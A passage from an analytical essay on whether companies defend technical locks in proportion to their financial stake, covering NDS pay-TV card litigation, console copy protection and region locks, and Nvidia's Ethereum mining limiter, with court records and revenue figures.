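A card supplier can also gain when somebody breaks a competitor's card, because the competitor's customers lose money and may look for a new supplier. A handful of suppliers were competing for a small number of operators, and The Register reported in 2008 that all of them studied their competitors' systems, including by trying to break them. Sky Italia, which moved all its subscribers to NDS technology, provided 11% of NDS's $556 million revenue in the year to June 2005, or about $61 million. News Corporation's ownership of Sky Italia probably explains that switch better than any break,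 but the sum gives an idea of how much a large operator could be worth to a supplier.

Several companies accused NDS of acting on that motive. In March 2002, the French broadcaster Canal+ sued it for more than $1 billion, alleging that NDS engineers in Israel had cracked the Canal+ card, which ITV Digital also used, and that NDS had then leaked the code to a hacking website. According to Pinsent Masons, NDS called the suit baseless and argued that its business plan provided for periodic replacement because anyone could eventually hack any card.

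Canal+ said it would issue new cards to its 6 million subscribers. It dropped its suit against NDS before trial, after News Corporation and Telecom Italia bought Telepiù, an Italian satellite service, from Canal+'s parent company, as Next TV's *Canal Plus Drops NDS Suit* reported.

EchoStar's case did reach a jury. According to Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Battle, Loses War In News Corp. Unit Piracy Case*, EchoStar alleged that NDS had reverse-engineered its cards, was behind the December 2000 posting, and wanted to damage the reputation of NagraStar, EchoStar's security supplier. EchoStar owned half of NagraStar. Testimony confirmed that NDS engineers in Haifa had reverse-engineered rival cards, but the engineers denied leaking anything.

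In May 2008, the jury found that NDS had broken federal and California law, but it awarded only $45.69 in actual damages and $1,500 in statutory damages. EchoStar had asked for about $185 million in actual damages and lost profits, plus far larger sums in penalties. According to the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling, *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010), the violation was a single test in which NDS intercepted EchoStar's signal, and the small award showed that the jury had rejected the claim that NDS was responsible for the posting. The court treated NDS as the winner and awarded it $17.9 million in legal fees. EchoStar paid $18.9 million, including interest and costs, in March 2012 after the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Pays NDS $18.9M To Resolve Hacking Litigation*.

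That month, the BBC's *Panorama* renewed the allegations, claiming that NDS had leaked ITV Digital's codes through a hacking website. NDS replied that it had used the site to track and catch hackers (Advanced Television, *NDS denies BBC pay-TV hack claims*, 2012). The record shows that NDS had a motive and that its engineers could break rival cards, but it does not show that NDS released what they found. The one jury that heard this claim in full did not believe it.

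EchoStar's piracy had other possible causes. According to Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates’ Booty*, NDS's lawyers told the jury that people had been posting weaknesses in EchoStar's system since at least 1998. They also said an EchoStar executive had testified that the chief executive thought the hardware should "last forever". After the verdict, World Screen's *NDS Escapes $1 Billion Piracy Claims* reported, NDS blamed Kudelski, the Swiss company behind NagraStar's technology, for spending too little on research, and credited its own record of "zero piracy" to hundreds of millions of dollars of investment. That would be good evidence that effort makes locks last if it hadn't come from a competitor. NDS had also supplied DirecTV's H card, which pirates copied for four years.

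## How did game royalties shape the way console makers defended their machines?

Console makers also lose money when their locks fail, but they lose it from games instead of subscriptions. A console maker takes a share of the price of each game that other companies publish for its machine, and it also sells its own games. Lori Wright, an Xbox vice president, testified about this business at Microsoft in May 2021, during the trial of Epic Games' lawsuit against Apple. According to the transcript filed with the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2021), Microsoft takes 30% of each sale in its Xbox Store, has never made a profit on the sale of a console, and recovers the loss over the years from games and subscriptions. Wright said the Xbox business would lose money without the commission.

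Wright's testimony helped Epic, which cited the console makers' losses to explain why it was suing Apple and not them. Axios' *Gaming console losses are a hot topic at Epic v. Apple trial* reported that Apple asked the court to disbelieve Wright because she had produced no documents to support her claim. Console makers typically take a 30% cut, but they don't all lose money on their consoles. Video Games Chronicle quoted the analyst Daniel Ahmad as saying that Sony's PlayStation 4 was profitable and that Nintendo had designed the Switch to make money as soon as possible. Thurrott, a technology news site, reported that court documents showed Sony's console business was losing money and Nintendo's was profitable.

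The console's signature check protects game revenue in two ways. Copied games fail the check, so players have to buy legitimate ones. Games the maker hasn't approved also fail, so publishers can't reach players without paying the commission. Microsoft's Windows store shows what the second effect may be worth. Rival stores can sell games on Windows, and Wright testified that Microsoft was cutting its commission there from 30% to 12% to stay competitive. Microsoft allows no rival store on the Xbox, and Wright knew of no plan to lower the rate there. The difference between the two rates is $10.80 on a $60 game. The two markets differ in other ways, but a console maker could evidently lose revenue if the check were broken, even if players paid for every game.

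### Can a console maker gain from piracy?

Breaking a console's copy protection can raise console sales, because a machine that plays copied games appeals to people who don't want to pay for them. Whether those sales help the maker depends on its profit or loss on each machine. As an invented example, suppose each honest owner buys ten games at $60 and the maker earns 30%, or $180 per owner. For every 100 owners, a break turns 10 into pirates and attracts 20 new buyers who never pay for a game. A maker that loses $50 per console loses $1,800 in commission and another $1,000 on the extra consoles. A maker that earns $50 per console loses only $800 overall, and with 40 new buyers it would gain $200. Subsidizing consoles therefore gives a maker more to lose from piracy and makes extra console sales less likely to offset the loss.

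Economists have found conditions in which console makers would want weak locks, though their models leave the subsidy out. Gürtler (2005), in *On Strategic Enabling of Product Piracy in the Market for Video Games*, modelled two makers that each decide how easy copying should be. If everyone who might want a console already buys one, weak protection wins no customers because the rival responds by cutting its price. Both makers then choose the strongest protection they can. If some people still have no console, both choose the weakest, because buyers will pay more for a machine that can play free games. The second result assumes that consoles cost nothing to make and that makers care more about hardware revenue than game revenue, which is the opposite of what Wright described.

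Console makers have more reason to protect their machines when they develop their own games. *Software piracy and outsourcing in two-sided markets* (Ishihara and Muller, 2020) models a single maker, also with hardware that costs nothing to produce. If the maker develops all the games itself, piracy always lowers its total profit, even though the maker sells more consoles or charges more for them. If outside publishers develop all the games and pay a licensing fee, more piracy can raise the maker's profit once piracy is already common, because the maker loses only the fee on each copied game.

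Real makers fall between these extremes, and Nintendo is closer to the first. Its own games brought in $89.2 million in the first year of its DS handheld console, or 53% of the device's game revenue. Microsoft relies more on other publishers. Wright guessed that Microsoft had developed fewer than 100 of about 3,500 Xbox games, although the number of titles is a poor measure of revenue.

Ishihara and Muller also examined US data on the DS and Sony's PlayStation Portable from 2004 to 2012. They used Google searches for two well-known hacking devices to measure how easy piracy was. When searches rose, outside publishers accounted for a larger share of new games, while the total number of new games did not change significantly. They did not estimate whether piracy increased console sales, so their study does not show whether either company gained from piracy overall.

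### What did Microsoft design the Xbox One to withstand?

Microsoft had plenty of reason to build a strong lock for the Xbox One, which it launched in 2013. Tony Chen, a Microsoft security engineer, had worked on Xbox security since 2011 and helped design the console with the chipmaker AMD, according to the company's profile, *Tony Chen*. He explained the team's thinking in a 2019 talk, which the firmware company 3mdeb summarised in *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019).

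A console's owner can replace any component outside the processor with an imitation, so Chen's team trusted only the processor, whose circuits are too small to alter cheaply. The team did not try to stop someone with a semiconductor laboratory, but it wanted a modification to cost more than ten games, or about $600, which was more than the console cost at launch.

At that price, a player who would otherwise buy ten games or fewer gains nothing by modifying the console. A player who would copy fifty games still gains, but few people buy that many. Microsoft would lose only about $180 in commission on ten copied games, and most of the remaining loss would fall on publishers. Microsoft still had reason to protect the publishers' share, since publishers could favour a rival console if too many people copied their games.

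The target only works if the cost applies to every console. An attack that takes years to develop but $20 to repeat would fall far below the target once somebody published the method. Microsoft therefore limited how much attackers could gain from one success. *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), an RE//verse conference abstract, explains that each layer of the console's software has its own protection and that the keys change between versions, so breaking one version does not give access to later updates or games. Pay-television operators had similarly protected themselves by putting their secrets in a card that they could replace. The only part Microsoft could not replace was the boot ROM, a small program in the processor's silicon that runs first.

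Microsoft also gave hobbyists a legal way to run home-made software. For $19, an owner could switch the Xbox One to a developer mode, according to the blog post *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026). A hobbyist with that option has much less reason to attack the lock, and pirates lose the benefit of the hobbyist's work. The evidence that Microsoft intended this effect is thin. A commenter in Hacker News' *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* remembered a Microsoft developer calling the mode a deliberate deterrent. Microsoft opened the mode to ordinary consoles only in 2016, so it can't explain why the lock held for the first two years or more.

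The PlayStation 4 held up less well than Chen (2019) claimed in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*. Chen said that it and the Xbox One had both lasted nearly six years without hackers enabling piracy or cheating, a first for game consoles. But by 2016, the hacker group fail0verflow had Linux running on the PlayStation 4, as its *Console Hacking 2016* describes. The group kept its methods private but thought that plenty of other people could find their own.

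The Xbox One's hardware defences held until March 2026, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a physical attack on its boot ROM. TechSpot called it the first public and reproducible breach of those defences. No update can repair the flaw because it is in the silicon, as Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) reported. But the attack works only on the original model and is impractical for wide use, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. The lock had also served its commercial purpose by then, because Microsoft had launched the console's successor more than five years earlier and few new Xbox One games remained to be protected.

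Attackers may have been less interested in the Xbox One. *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* points out that Microsoft's own Xbox One games are all available on Windows, where pirates could get them without breaking a console, and that the hardware had no special capability that would attract researchers. This probably reduced the number of skilled attackers, but console owners without a gaming PC would still have had a motive, because they could save money on every copied game.

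### What did console makers do after a break?

Sony originally let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux, a free operating system, but dropped the option from the slimmer model it launched in September 2009. A few months later, a hacker known as Geohot found a way past the console's hypervisor, the software that kept Linux away from the most sensitive parts of the machine. According to fail0verflow's *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), the method was unreliable and needed awkward hardware, and at first nobody knew what to do with the result.

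Sony responded by disabling Linux on consoles people already owned. In PlayStation Blog's *PS3 Firmware (v3.21) Update* (2010), dated 28 March, it cited "security concerns" and announced that an update on 1 April would remove the option to run Linux. Owners who refused the update would lose online play and any new games or Blu-ray films that required it. Sony may have had a second motive, since someone who bought a subsidised console to use as a cheap computer might never buy a game. The US Air Force, for example, was linking PlayStation 3s together for computing research.

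The decision led to seven lawsuits, the first filed on 27 April 2010. A judge dismissed the combined case, an appeals court partly revived it, and in January 2017 a later judge refused to give final approval to a first settlement. Sony then agreed to pay $3.75 million while denying wrongdoing, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *In Re Sony PS3 "Other OS" Litigation* (2018). The lawyers received $1.25 million of that, leaving at most $2.5 million for US owners.

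If Sony earned 30% on a $60 game, the settlement cost it the commission on about 208,000 games, a small number for a console with tens of millions of owners. Sony also paid its own legal costs, and some customers commenting on the announcement promised never to buy from it again. Even so, the expected penalty for removing a feature was probably far smaller than the game revenue Sony thought it was protecting.

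Removing Linux support may have made the PlayStation 3's lock less secure. At fail0verflow's talk, Michael Steil, who had tracked console security for years, argued that hackers had broken nearly every console since the first PlayStation to run their own software, with piracy as a side effect. The PlayStation 3 lasted four years, but it was broken only 12 months after Sony closed it to Linux, which is about how long Microsoft's similarly protected Xbox 360 lasted. Steil acknowledged that this was only a correlation and left open whether the people who finally broke the PlayStation 3 wanted home-made software or copied games. The speakers also had an interest in the argument, as hobbyists who wanted consoles to run Linux.

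In November 2009, Microsoft banned a large number of modified Xbox 360s from Xbox Live, its online service. Press estimates ran as high as a million consoles, while Microsoft said only that the bans affected a small share of its 20 million members. A banned console can still play copied games offline, but an owner who wants to play online again has to buy another console, which makes modification more expensive. The threat works best on people who value online play, who are probably also more likely to buy games.

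Nintendo relied on updates, revised hardware and the courts. By December 2010, it had released nine updates for its Wii console. The hacking group fail0verflow thought eight of them were mainly attempts to close security holes, but hackers kept finding new ones. The group estimated that Nintendo had made about 30 million of its 73 million Wiis before it corrected one hardware flaw, which left roughly 40% of the consoles permanently open to attacks that used it. About a million people, or just over 1% of owners, had installed the group's software for running home-made programs. That figure does not count owners who only played copied discs, so it does not measure how common piracy was.

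Nintendo faced the same problem with the Switch, launched in March 2017. In April 2018, researchers published a flaw in the boot ROM of the console's Nvidia processor. Nintendo could not fix it with an update, so it began selling units without the flaw later that year, but the consoles it had already sold stayed vulnerable.

Nintendo couldn't fix those consoles, so it had more reason to go after the people who supplied tools for exploiting them. Team Xecuter sold devices and software that let people play copied games on the Switch and other consoles. US prosecutors charged three of its members in 2020, and one of them, Gary Bowser, was sentenced to 40 months in prison in February 2022. Bowser agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in the criminal case and $10 million in a separate civil suit. In 2024, Nintendo sued the company behind Yuzu, a program that let people play Switch games on other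 devices. The company settled within about a week, agreeing to pay $2.4 million and stop distributing Yuzu.

Few individuals could ever pay $14.5 million, so Nintendo probably cared more about ending the supply and deterring other sellers than about the money. Taxpayers also paid for the prosecutions, so Nintendo's own spending was only part of what it took to defend its lock.

### Which locks did they relax?

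Console makers have been much less determined to keep region locks, which stop a console from playing games sold in another part of the world. Like DVD region codes, these locks let companies set different prices or release dates for each region. Sony's PlayStation 3 had no region lock on games. Microsoft announced one for the Xbox One in June 2013 and withdrew it the same month after customers complained. Nintendo locked the Wii U and 3DS but let the later Switch play games from any region.

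The maker still earns a royalty on an imported game, so it loses far less when an owner gets around a region lock than when one plays a pirated copy. If the royalty is 30% and a $60 game sells for $40 abroad, the maker loses $6 when a player imports the game and $18 when a player copies it instead of buying it. Publishers lose more from imports than makers do, but they do not control the console.

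Region locks may also weaken copy protection, the more valuable lock. According to Gürtler, modchips, the add-on chips that let PlayStations run copied games, were originally meant for playing games imported from the United States and Japan. The region lock therefore gave paying customers a reason to buy a chip that also allowed piracy, and made it easier for shops to sell one legally. Removing the lock took away that reason, just as Microsoft's developer mode gave hobbyists one less reason to attack the Xbox One.

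The makers did not publish this reasoning, and region locks were becoming less useful anyway. Publishers increasingly released games worldwide on the same day, and download stores could set a different price in each country without a lock on the console.

### Did the stake delay the first break?

| Console | Launched | Hardware sold at a loss? | When attackers first got past the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
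| Xbox | 2001 | Yes | Soon after launch |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | Yes | Early, for copied discs; about a year for home-made software |
| Wii | 2006 | No | Almost at once, for copied discs; about a year for home-made software |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | Yes, at first | About four years |
| PlayStation 4 | 2013 | Disputed | Within about three years |
| Xbox One | 2013 | Yes | More than 12 years |
| Switch | 2017 | No | About a year |

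Microsoft's first three consoles are the best comparison, because the company and its business model stayed much the same. Hackers modified the original Xbox soon after its launch, according to Schaefer's *How Hardware Hacking Constitutes Grey Markets*. They got copied games running on the Xbox 360 by altering its disc drive, which had weaker protection than the processor. The Xbox One resisted hacking for more than 12 years. Microsoft's stake in game royalties hardly changed, so it can't explain such a large improvement. Microsoft had learned from two earlier failures, and its engineers could design the Xbox One's processor with AMD from the start.

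Game revenue probably still mattered, because without it Microsoft would have had little reason to pay for that work. But having a lot to lose did not guarantee a strong design. Nintendo earned more than half of the game revenue on the DS from its own titles, so piracy could hurt it badly, yet the Wii had one of the weakest locks in the table. According to fail0verflow, the Wii checked programs when owners installed them but not each time they ran. Nintendo made a profit on the Wii hardware, which may have made the risk of piracy easier to accept.

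Console makers responded more consistently once a machine had been broken. Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo all kept spending on their locks for years afterward, whether or not they made money on the hardware. In this industry, having more money at stake mainly strengthened the response to a break. It delayed the first break only when the maker also knew how to build a better lock. The two consoles that lasted longest, the PlayStation 3 and the Xbox One, also let hobbyists run their own software for at least part of that time, so they may have lasted partly because attackers had less reason to break them.

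## Did Nvidia want its mining limiter to hold?

Television operators and console makers clearly lost money when people bypassed their locks. Nvidia's interest in its mining limiter is harder to judge, because the miners it was trying to deter were also buying its cards.

Until 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum depended on miners, who earned new coins by using computers to try vast numbers of calculations called hashes. Graphics cards do this well. A miner's income depends on a card's hash rate, the number of hashes it tries each second, so capping this rate makes the card less profitable for miners without slowing down games.

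Nvidia had already been through one mining boom, when the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, rose from under $10 to nearly $800 during 2017. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later examined what Nvidia had told investors at the time. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of NVIDIA Corporation* (2022), senior managers privately wanted to "capture the cryptomining demand" while sheltering the gaming business from miners. Nvidia therefore launched a separate line of mining-only cards, the Cryptocurrency Mining Processor (CMP), and marketed it to large mining operations.

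Miners bought gaming cards anyway. Sales staff, especially in China, reported the extra demand, and internal estimates suggested that mining was a significant reason gaming revenue had grown 52% in one quarter and 25% in the next. Nvidia told investors about its sales of mining cards but not about mining's effect on gaming revenue. In May 2022 it agreed to pay $5.5 million, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

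The order concerns disclosure, and it describes what managers wanted more than three years before Nvidia introduced the limiter. They could reasonably want to sell to both miners and gamers, since a company can profit from each group by selling them different cards. In 2017, nothing stopped miners from buying the gaming card. Nvidia's 2021 limiter was an attempt to deter them, so it served to separate the two markets as well as to help gamers.

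### How much were miners worth?

Nvidia published its revenue from mining-only cards for each quarter of its 2022 financial year (February 2021 to January 2022). The figures below come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results* and *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2022 Results*. The first-quarter figure for mining cards comes from The Standard's *Nvidia rakes in US155m from crypto mining chips*.

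| Quarter ending | Mining-only cards | Gaming products |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May 2021 | $155 million | $2,760 million |
| 1 August 2021 | $266 million | $3,061 million |
| 31 October 2021 | $105 million | $3,221 million |
| 30 January 2022 | $24 million | $3,420 million |
| Full year | $550 million | $12,462 million |

Mining cards brought in about 2% of Nvidia's $26.9 billion revenue that year. In each of the next two quarters, Nvidia called their sales "nominal", Cryptonewz (2022) reported. Sales had already fallen short of Nvidia's $400 million forecast for the quarter ending in August 2021, before anyone published a way around the limiter on the newer gaming cards. The more likely cause is that ether lost more than half its price between May and July, while China was shutting down mining farms.

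The larger unknown is how many gaming cards miners bought. Nvidia can't see who ends up with them because it sells chips to card manufacturers, which sell to distributors. On a February 2021 earnings call, the finance chief, Colette Kress, cited analysts' estimates that mining had contributed $100 million to $300 million to the latest quarter's revenue (AlphaStreet, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q4 2021 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2021). That would be 4% to 12% of gaming revenue. The market-research firm Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners bought about 700,000 graphics cards, from all makers, in the first three months of 2021.

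Visible sales to miners can be a small part of the total, judging by the earlier boom. In 2019 an analyst at the investment bank RBC estimated Nvidia's mining revenue for 2017 and 2018 at $1.95 billion, more than three times the $602 million the company had reported.

### The limiter from launch to removal

On 18 February 2021, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that it would halve the Ethereum hash rate of the RTX 3060, a new GeForce gaming card, and launch a separate line of cards for mining. The RTX 3060's driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, would detect the Ethereum algorithm and slow it down. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*, an Nvidia spokesman said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware also prevented anyone from removing the limit.

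Halving the hash rate made mining less attractive but still possible. An unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn about $5 a day in profit in March 2021, according to *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021). At the list price of $329, it would have paid for itself in 66 days. A limited card would have taken at least 132 days, and longer if its electricity use fell by less than half. Cards sold for well above the list price, so both would have taken longer.

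Nvidia itself broke the limiter within three weeks of the launch. A driver it released to developers left out part of the limiting code, and the card accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it, and it had no expiry date. Some readers of Smith's article suspected that Nvidia had done this on purpose. That seems unlikely, because a leak meant to please Nvidia's biggest mining customers would have been more useful to them. The driver worked only on Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux, and other checks that hampered mining stayed in place.

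A new driver reinstated the limit in late April, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported, but owners of existing cards could keep using the leaked driver. Nvidia therefore began shipping revised RTX 3060s in mid-May with firmware that did not work with older drivers, much as Nintendo had done with the Switch.

On 18 May Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards and labelled their boxes "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR). Wuebbling wrote in Nvidia's announcement, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, that the change did not affect cards people had already bought. Those models had been on sale without a limit since the previous autumn. LHR cards made up more than 80% of shipments of the current GeForce generation that quarter, and nearly all desktop shipments by the end of the financial year. TechSpot, in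 *Nvidia's quarterly revenue reaches an all-time high of $6.5 billion*, took the 80% figure to suggest that most cards were reaching gamers, but a miner could still buy an LHR card and mine with it at half speed.

In August 2021 the developers of NBMiner, a mining program, found a way to run LHR cards at about 70% of their full mining speed. Other miners recovered the lost capacity by mining Ethereum and a second currency at the same time. The RTX 3050 and a 12-gigabyte RTX 3080, which Nvidia launched in January 2022, had a revised limiter that the existing tools did not defeat for several months.

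In February 2022 Lapsus$, a hacking group that extorted companies, said it had stolen about a terabyte of Nvidia's data and demanded that the company remove its mining limiter, LHR, from its cards. Nvidia confirmed that the attackers had taken employee credentials and proprietary information, but it kept the limiter. Its refusal is weak evidence of how much it valued the limiter, since a company that gives in to one extortionist can expect more of them.

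In May 2022 NiceHash, a marketplace for mining power, released software that restored the full mining speed of most LHR cards, and NBMiner soon followed. Nvidia did not announce a fix. Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, and about a month later a new Nvidia driver lifted the limit. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports a test on Ethereum Classic, a similar but much smaller currency, in which an RTX 3080 Ti's hash rate rose from 75 to 103 million hashes per second.

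Nvidia left the limiter's removal out of the driver's release notes. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) interpreted the removal as a last attempt to clear old stock. PC Gamer found that implausible, because mining other currencies no longer covered the cost of electricity and few miners were left to buy the cards.

| Break | Speed restored | What Nvidia did | Delay | Mining-card revenue that quarter |
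|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021, Nvidia's own driver | Full, on some set-ups | Withdrew the driver, issued a new one, revised the card | Days, about six weeks and about two months | $155 million |
| August 2021, NBMiner | About 70% | Fitted a revised limiter to two new models | About five months | $105 million |
| May 2022, NiceHash and NBMiner | Full, on most cards | Announced no repair | None before removal | "Nominal" |

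Nvidia's response weakened as its mining cards stopped selling, which the theory of vendor stakes predicts. But the later breaks were also harder to fix. In March 2021 the engineers only had to put back code they had left out, whereas the later mining programs had found weaknesses in how the limiter detected mining. By May 2022 Nvidia was also a few months from launching its next generation of cards, and Ethereum's developers were preparing to end mining, so any vendor would have had less reason to spend money on the limiter.

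### Was a miner's money as good as a gamer's?

Nvidia made money from cards sold to miners, and it was not trying to drive them away. In January 2021, a month before Nvidia announced the limiter, Kress told a conference that the company could restart production of its mining cards if it saw a "meaningful amount" of demand, according to The Block's *Nvidia could make crypto mining GPUs again if there's demand, says CFO* (2021). Nvidia could have blocked Ethereum mining outright or limited every new gaming card, but it did neither.

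The exemption for the RTX 3090, Nvidia's best gaming card for mining, is the most suspicious of these choices. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060*, explained that the card's $1,500 price made it a poor investment for miners. At up to 120 million hashes per second, it cost about $12.50 per million. But Nvidia limited the RTX 3080 Ti, which was almost as poor a deal. That card launched in June 2021 for $1,199, or between $11 and $12 per million at the unlimited speed PC Gamer measured. Nvidia may have cared more about the profit on each RTX 3090 than about keeping miners away from it.

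Nvidia also brought no known lawsuit against NiceHash, an established company that advertised its success in defeating the limiter. Nintendo, by contrast, sued the makers of the program that let people play Switch games on other devices.

The argument that Nvidia benefited from miners has a serious weakness. In early 2021 Nvidia could not make enough cards to meet demand, so a card sold to a miner was usually one that a gamer couldn't buy. Kress said that gaming revenue in the latest quarter "probably would have been the same with or without crypto", according to GameSpot's *Nvidia Doesn't Believe Crypto Mining Is The Reason For GPU Shortages*. If so, the limiter cost Nvidia almost nothing in sales. Although Kress had an interest in playing down mining, and had admitted a few weeks earlier that Nvidia could not tell how much demand came from miners, the cards were out of stock almost everywhere.

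Nvidia didn't gain much from miners' willingness to pay more, either. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said it had not raised GeForce prices despite the demand, according to 80 Level's *CMPs and Reduced Hash Rates to Avoid Price Growth for GeForce RTX*. Most of the extra money therefore went to retailers and resellers. Mining-only cards gave Nvidia a way to collect some of it, because they sold for higher prices than gaming cards, according to Smith. Nvidia also said it made them from chips that didn't meet the standard for gaming cards, so each sale brought in money from chips that might otherwise have gone unsold.

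Nvidia's plan to sell mining cards depended on its gaming cards being worse for mining. TechCentral noted that miners often preferred gaming cards because they could resell them. Mining-only cards had little second-hand value because they had no screen output, so gamers had little use for them. Nvidia needed the limiter to offset that disadvantage. Up to $550 million a year in revenue depended on it, though the actual amount was smaller because some miners would have bought mining cards anyway.

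Nvidia had another reason to want miners to leave gaming cards alone. When the price of ether collapsed in 2018, miners sold their used cards to gamers, who then bought fewer new ones. Nvidia's forecast fell well below what investors expected, and its share price dropped. Suppose that during a shortage Nvidia makes 100 cards, and miners buy all of them instead of gamers. A year later the miners resell 60, and half of those replace the sale of a new card. Nvidia has sold the same 100 cards it would have sold anyway, but it loses 30 later sales. A vendor in that position has a financial reason to want the limiter to hold, even if it doesn't care about gamers.

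That changes once cards are no longer scarce. If the same 100 cards would otherwise stay on the shelf, the miners add 100 sales and take away 30, for a net gain of 70. The limiter therefore probably went from helping Nvidia to hurting it at some point in 2022, as supply improved. But few miners were buying by then, so Nvidia had little to gain or lose by letting the limiter lapse.

In 2021 Huang claimed to have protected Nvidia from the worst of any mining crash, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia hedges against cryptocurrency hangover with new line of chips*. Gaming revenue then fell 44% in one quarter in mid-2022, close to the 46% fall at the end of 2018. Nvidia blamed a weakening economy and excess stock at retailers, and gamers who had bought cards during the pandemic had less reason to buy another. Miners also owned many cards from before the limiter existed. The limiter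 may have made the slump milder, but it did not prevent one.

Nvidia probably did want the limiter to hold in 2021, though not enough to give up sales of its most expensive gaming card. Its public motive was goodwill among gamers, who could not find cards at normal prices. In the February call Kress said, "We would like GeForce GPUs to end up with gamers." An announcement can earn goodwill even if the lock behind it is weak, so this motive alone does not show that Nvidia wanted the limiter to hold. But a sham would not have needed new firmware and revised cards after the March leak, or an extension to three more models that were already selling out. By mid-2022 Nvidia had little reason to care whether the limiter held. Export controls later created a similar conflict over AI chips, with far more money involved.

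AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in graphics cards, faced the same miners and the same frustrated gamers, but chose not to limit mining. In March 2021 one of its product managers, Nish Neelalojanan, said, "We will not be blocking any workload, not just mining for that matter." According to PC Gamer's *AMD refuses to limit cryptocurrency mining*, AMD's most powerful cards computed only about 58 to 64 million Ethereum hashes per second, roughly half as many as the RTX 3090, because AMD had designed their memory around games. This made miners less of a problem for AMD. AMD would also have struggled to enforce a limit on Linux, where its drivers are open source and anyone can read and change the code. AMD's refusal shows that Nvidia could also have chosen not to limit mining, and that gamers' anger was not enough to force a vendor to act.

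### Did Nvidia defend its own margins for longer?

Nvidia has other locks that protect its profits more directly. They separate its gaming cards from its cards for professional designers and data centres, which use closely related chips but sell for several times the price. These locks are a useful comparison with the mining limiter because the vendor, and often the chip design, is the same.

In late 2017, Nvidia added a term to its GeForce driver licence that barred companies from using the software in data centres, except for "blockchain processing", which includes mining. The rule protected sales of data-centre cards but left miners free to run warehouses full of gaming cards. Nvidia added it during the mining boom that the SEC later examined.

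| Lock | What it protected | How well it held | What Nvidia did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that stopped GeForce drivers from running in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) | Sales of professional cards for servers | Hobbyists found ways around it for years from about 2014 | Dropped the block in March 2021 |
| Licensed virtual GPUs, which let several virtual machines share one card | Licence fees and data-centre cards | About eight years, until a 2021 tool enabled them on some gaming cards | Had already moved newer cards to a design that relied on hardware support |
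| Professional features in the driver | Sales of workstation cards | Hobbyists turned some gaming cards into their professional versions in the 2000s | Opened some features to a high-end consumer card in 2017, after AMD offered them on a rival card |
| Limit on simultaneous video encoding | Sales of professional cards for streaming | Users have patched the driver since about 2018 | Raised the limit several times from 2020 |
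| Signed firmware, which stops owners from loading their own | Several of the other locks | From 2014 until tools partly bypassed the checks in 2023 | Kept the signature requirement |

Nvidia did not defend all of its other restrictions for longer than the mining limiter. The virtual-machine check and the limit on video encoding had well-known workarounds for years, and Nvidia relaxed both. It guarded its restrictions on virtual GPUs and its firmware signing much more carefully, and these lasted about eight and nine years respectively. The mining limiter on the LHR cards lasted about three months before a partial break and about a year before a full one.

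Nvidia's larger financial stake could explain why the restriction on virtual GPUs held up better than the video-encoding limit. Companies pay recurring licence fees for virtual GPUs and buy expensive cards to run them, whereas few people would buy a professional card just to encode a few more video streams. The timing weakens this explanation, though. Nvidia launched its first cards with the newer virtual-GPU design in 2020, before the 2021 tool appeared, so the change was not a response to the break. Engineers may have made it for performance or security reasons.

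The limiter also had a harder technical job. A lock on virtual GPUs only has to withhold a feature. The mining limiter had to recognise one calculation from its behaviour and slow it down, while letting every other calculation run at full speed. Smith noted that Ethereum was easy to tell apart from games, but that was before mining programs had any reason to disguise it. The successful mining programs mostly left the signed firmware on the LHR cards alone and got around the detection. The limiter therefore failed even though the signing technology it depended on held for years in another role.

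Miners were also better-funded attackers than hobbyists. At Smith's figure of $5 a day, removing the limit was worth at least $2.50 a day for each RTX 3060. A farm with 1,000 of them would have gained more than $900,000 over a year if ether had kept its price. Developers of mining programs usually take a small percentage of what their users earn, so the first to beat the limiter could expect to earn money from it. Somebody who wants to share a gaming card between two virtual machines at home has no similar way to make money.

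Data-centre customers often have reasons to pay besides the lock. A bank or hospital wants technical support, a warranty and software that keeps working after updates, and its lawyers would object to breaching the licence. A lock that any skilled hobbyist can defeat may therefore still keep nearly all of those customers. Miners wanted none of those things, so Nvidia could rely only on the limiter.

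## What happens when the company that enforces a lock is not the one that benefits?

Nvidia's mining limiter protected at least some of Nvidia's own revenue. With many other locks, the device maker must enforce and pay for a restriction that protects another company's money or the public's safety. This is a split incentive, a term economists also use for rented homes where the landlord buys the boiler and the tenant pays for the fuel, so the landlord has little reason to buy an efficient one.

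The Gordon–Loeb model predicts that a vendor enforcing a lock for another company's benefit will spend almost nothing on protecting it, because others bear nearly all the loss if it is broken. In practice, the beneficiary often has some influence over the vendor. It may buy the devices, control a licence the vendor needs, or do part of the enforcement itself.

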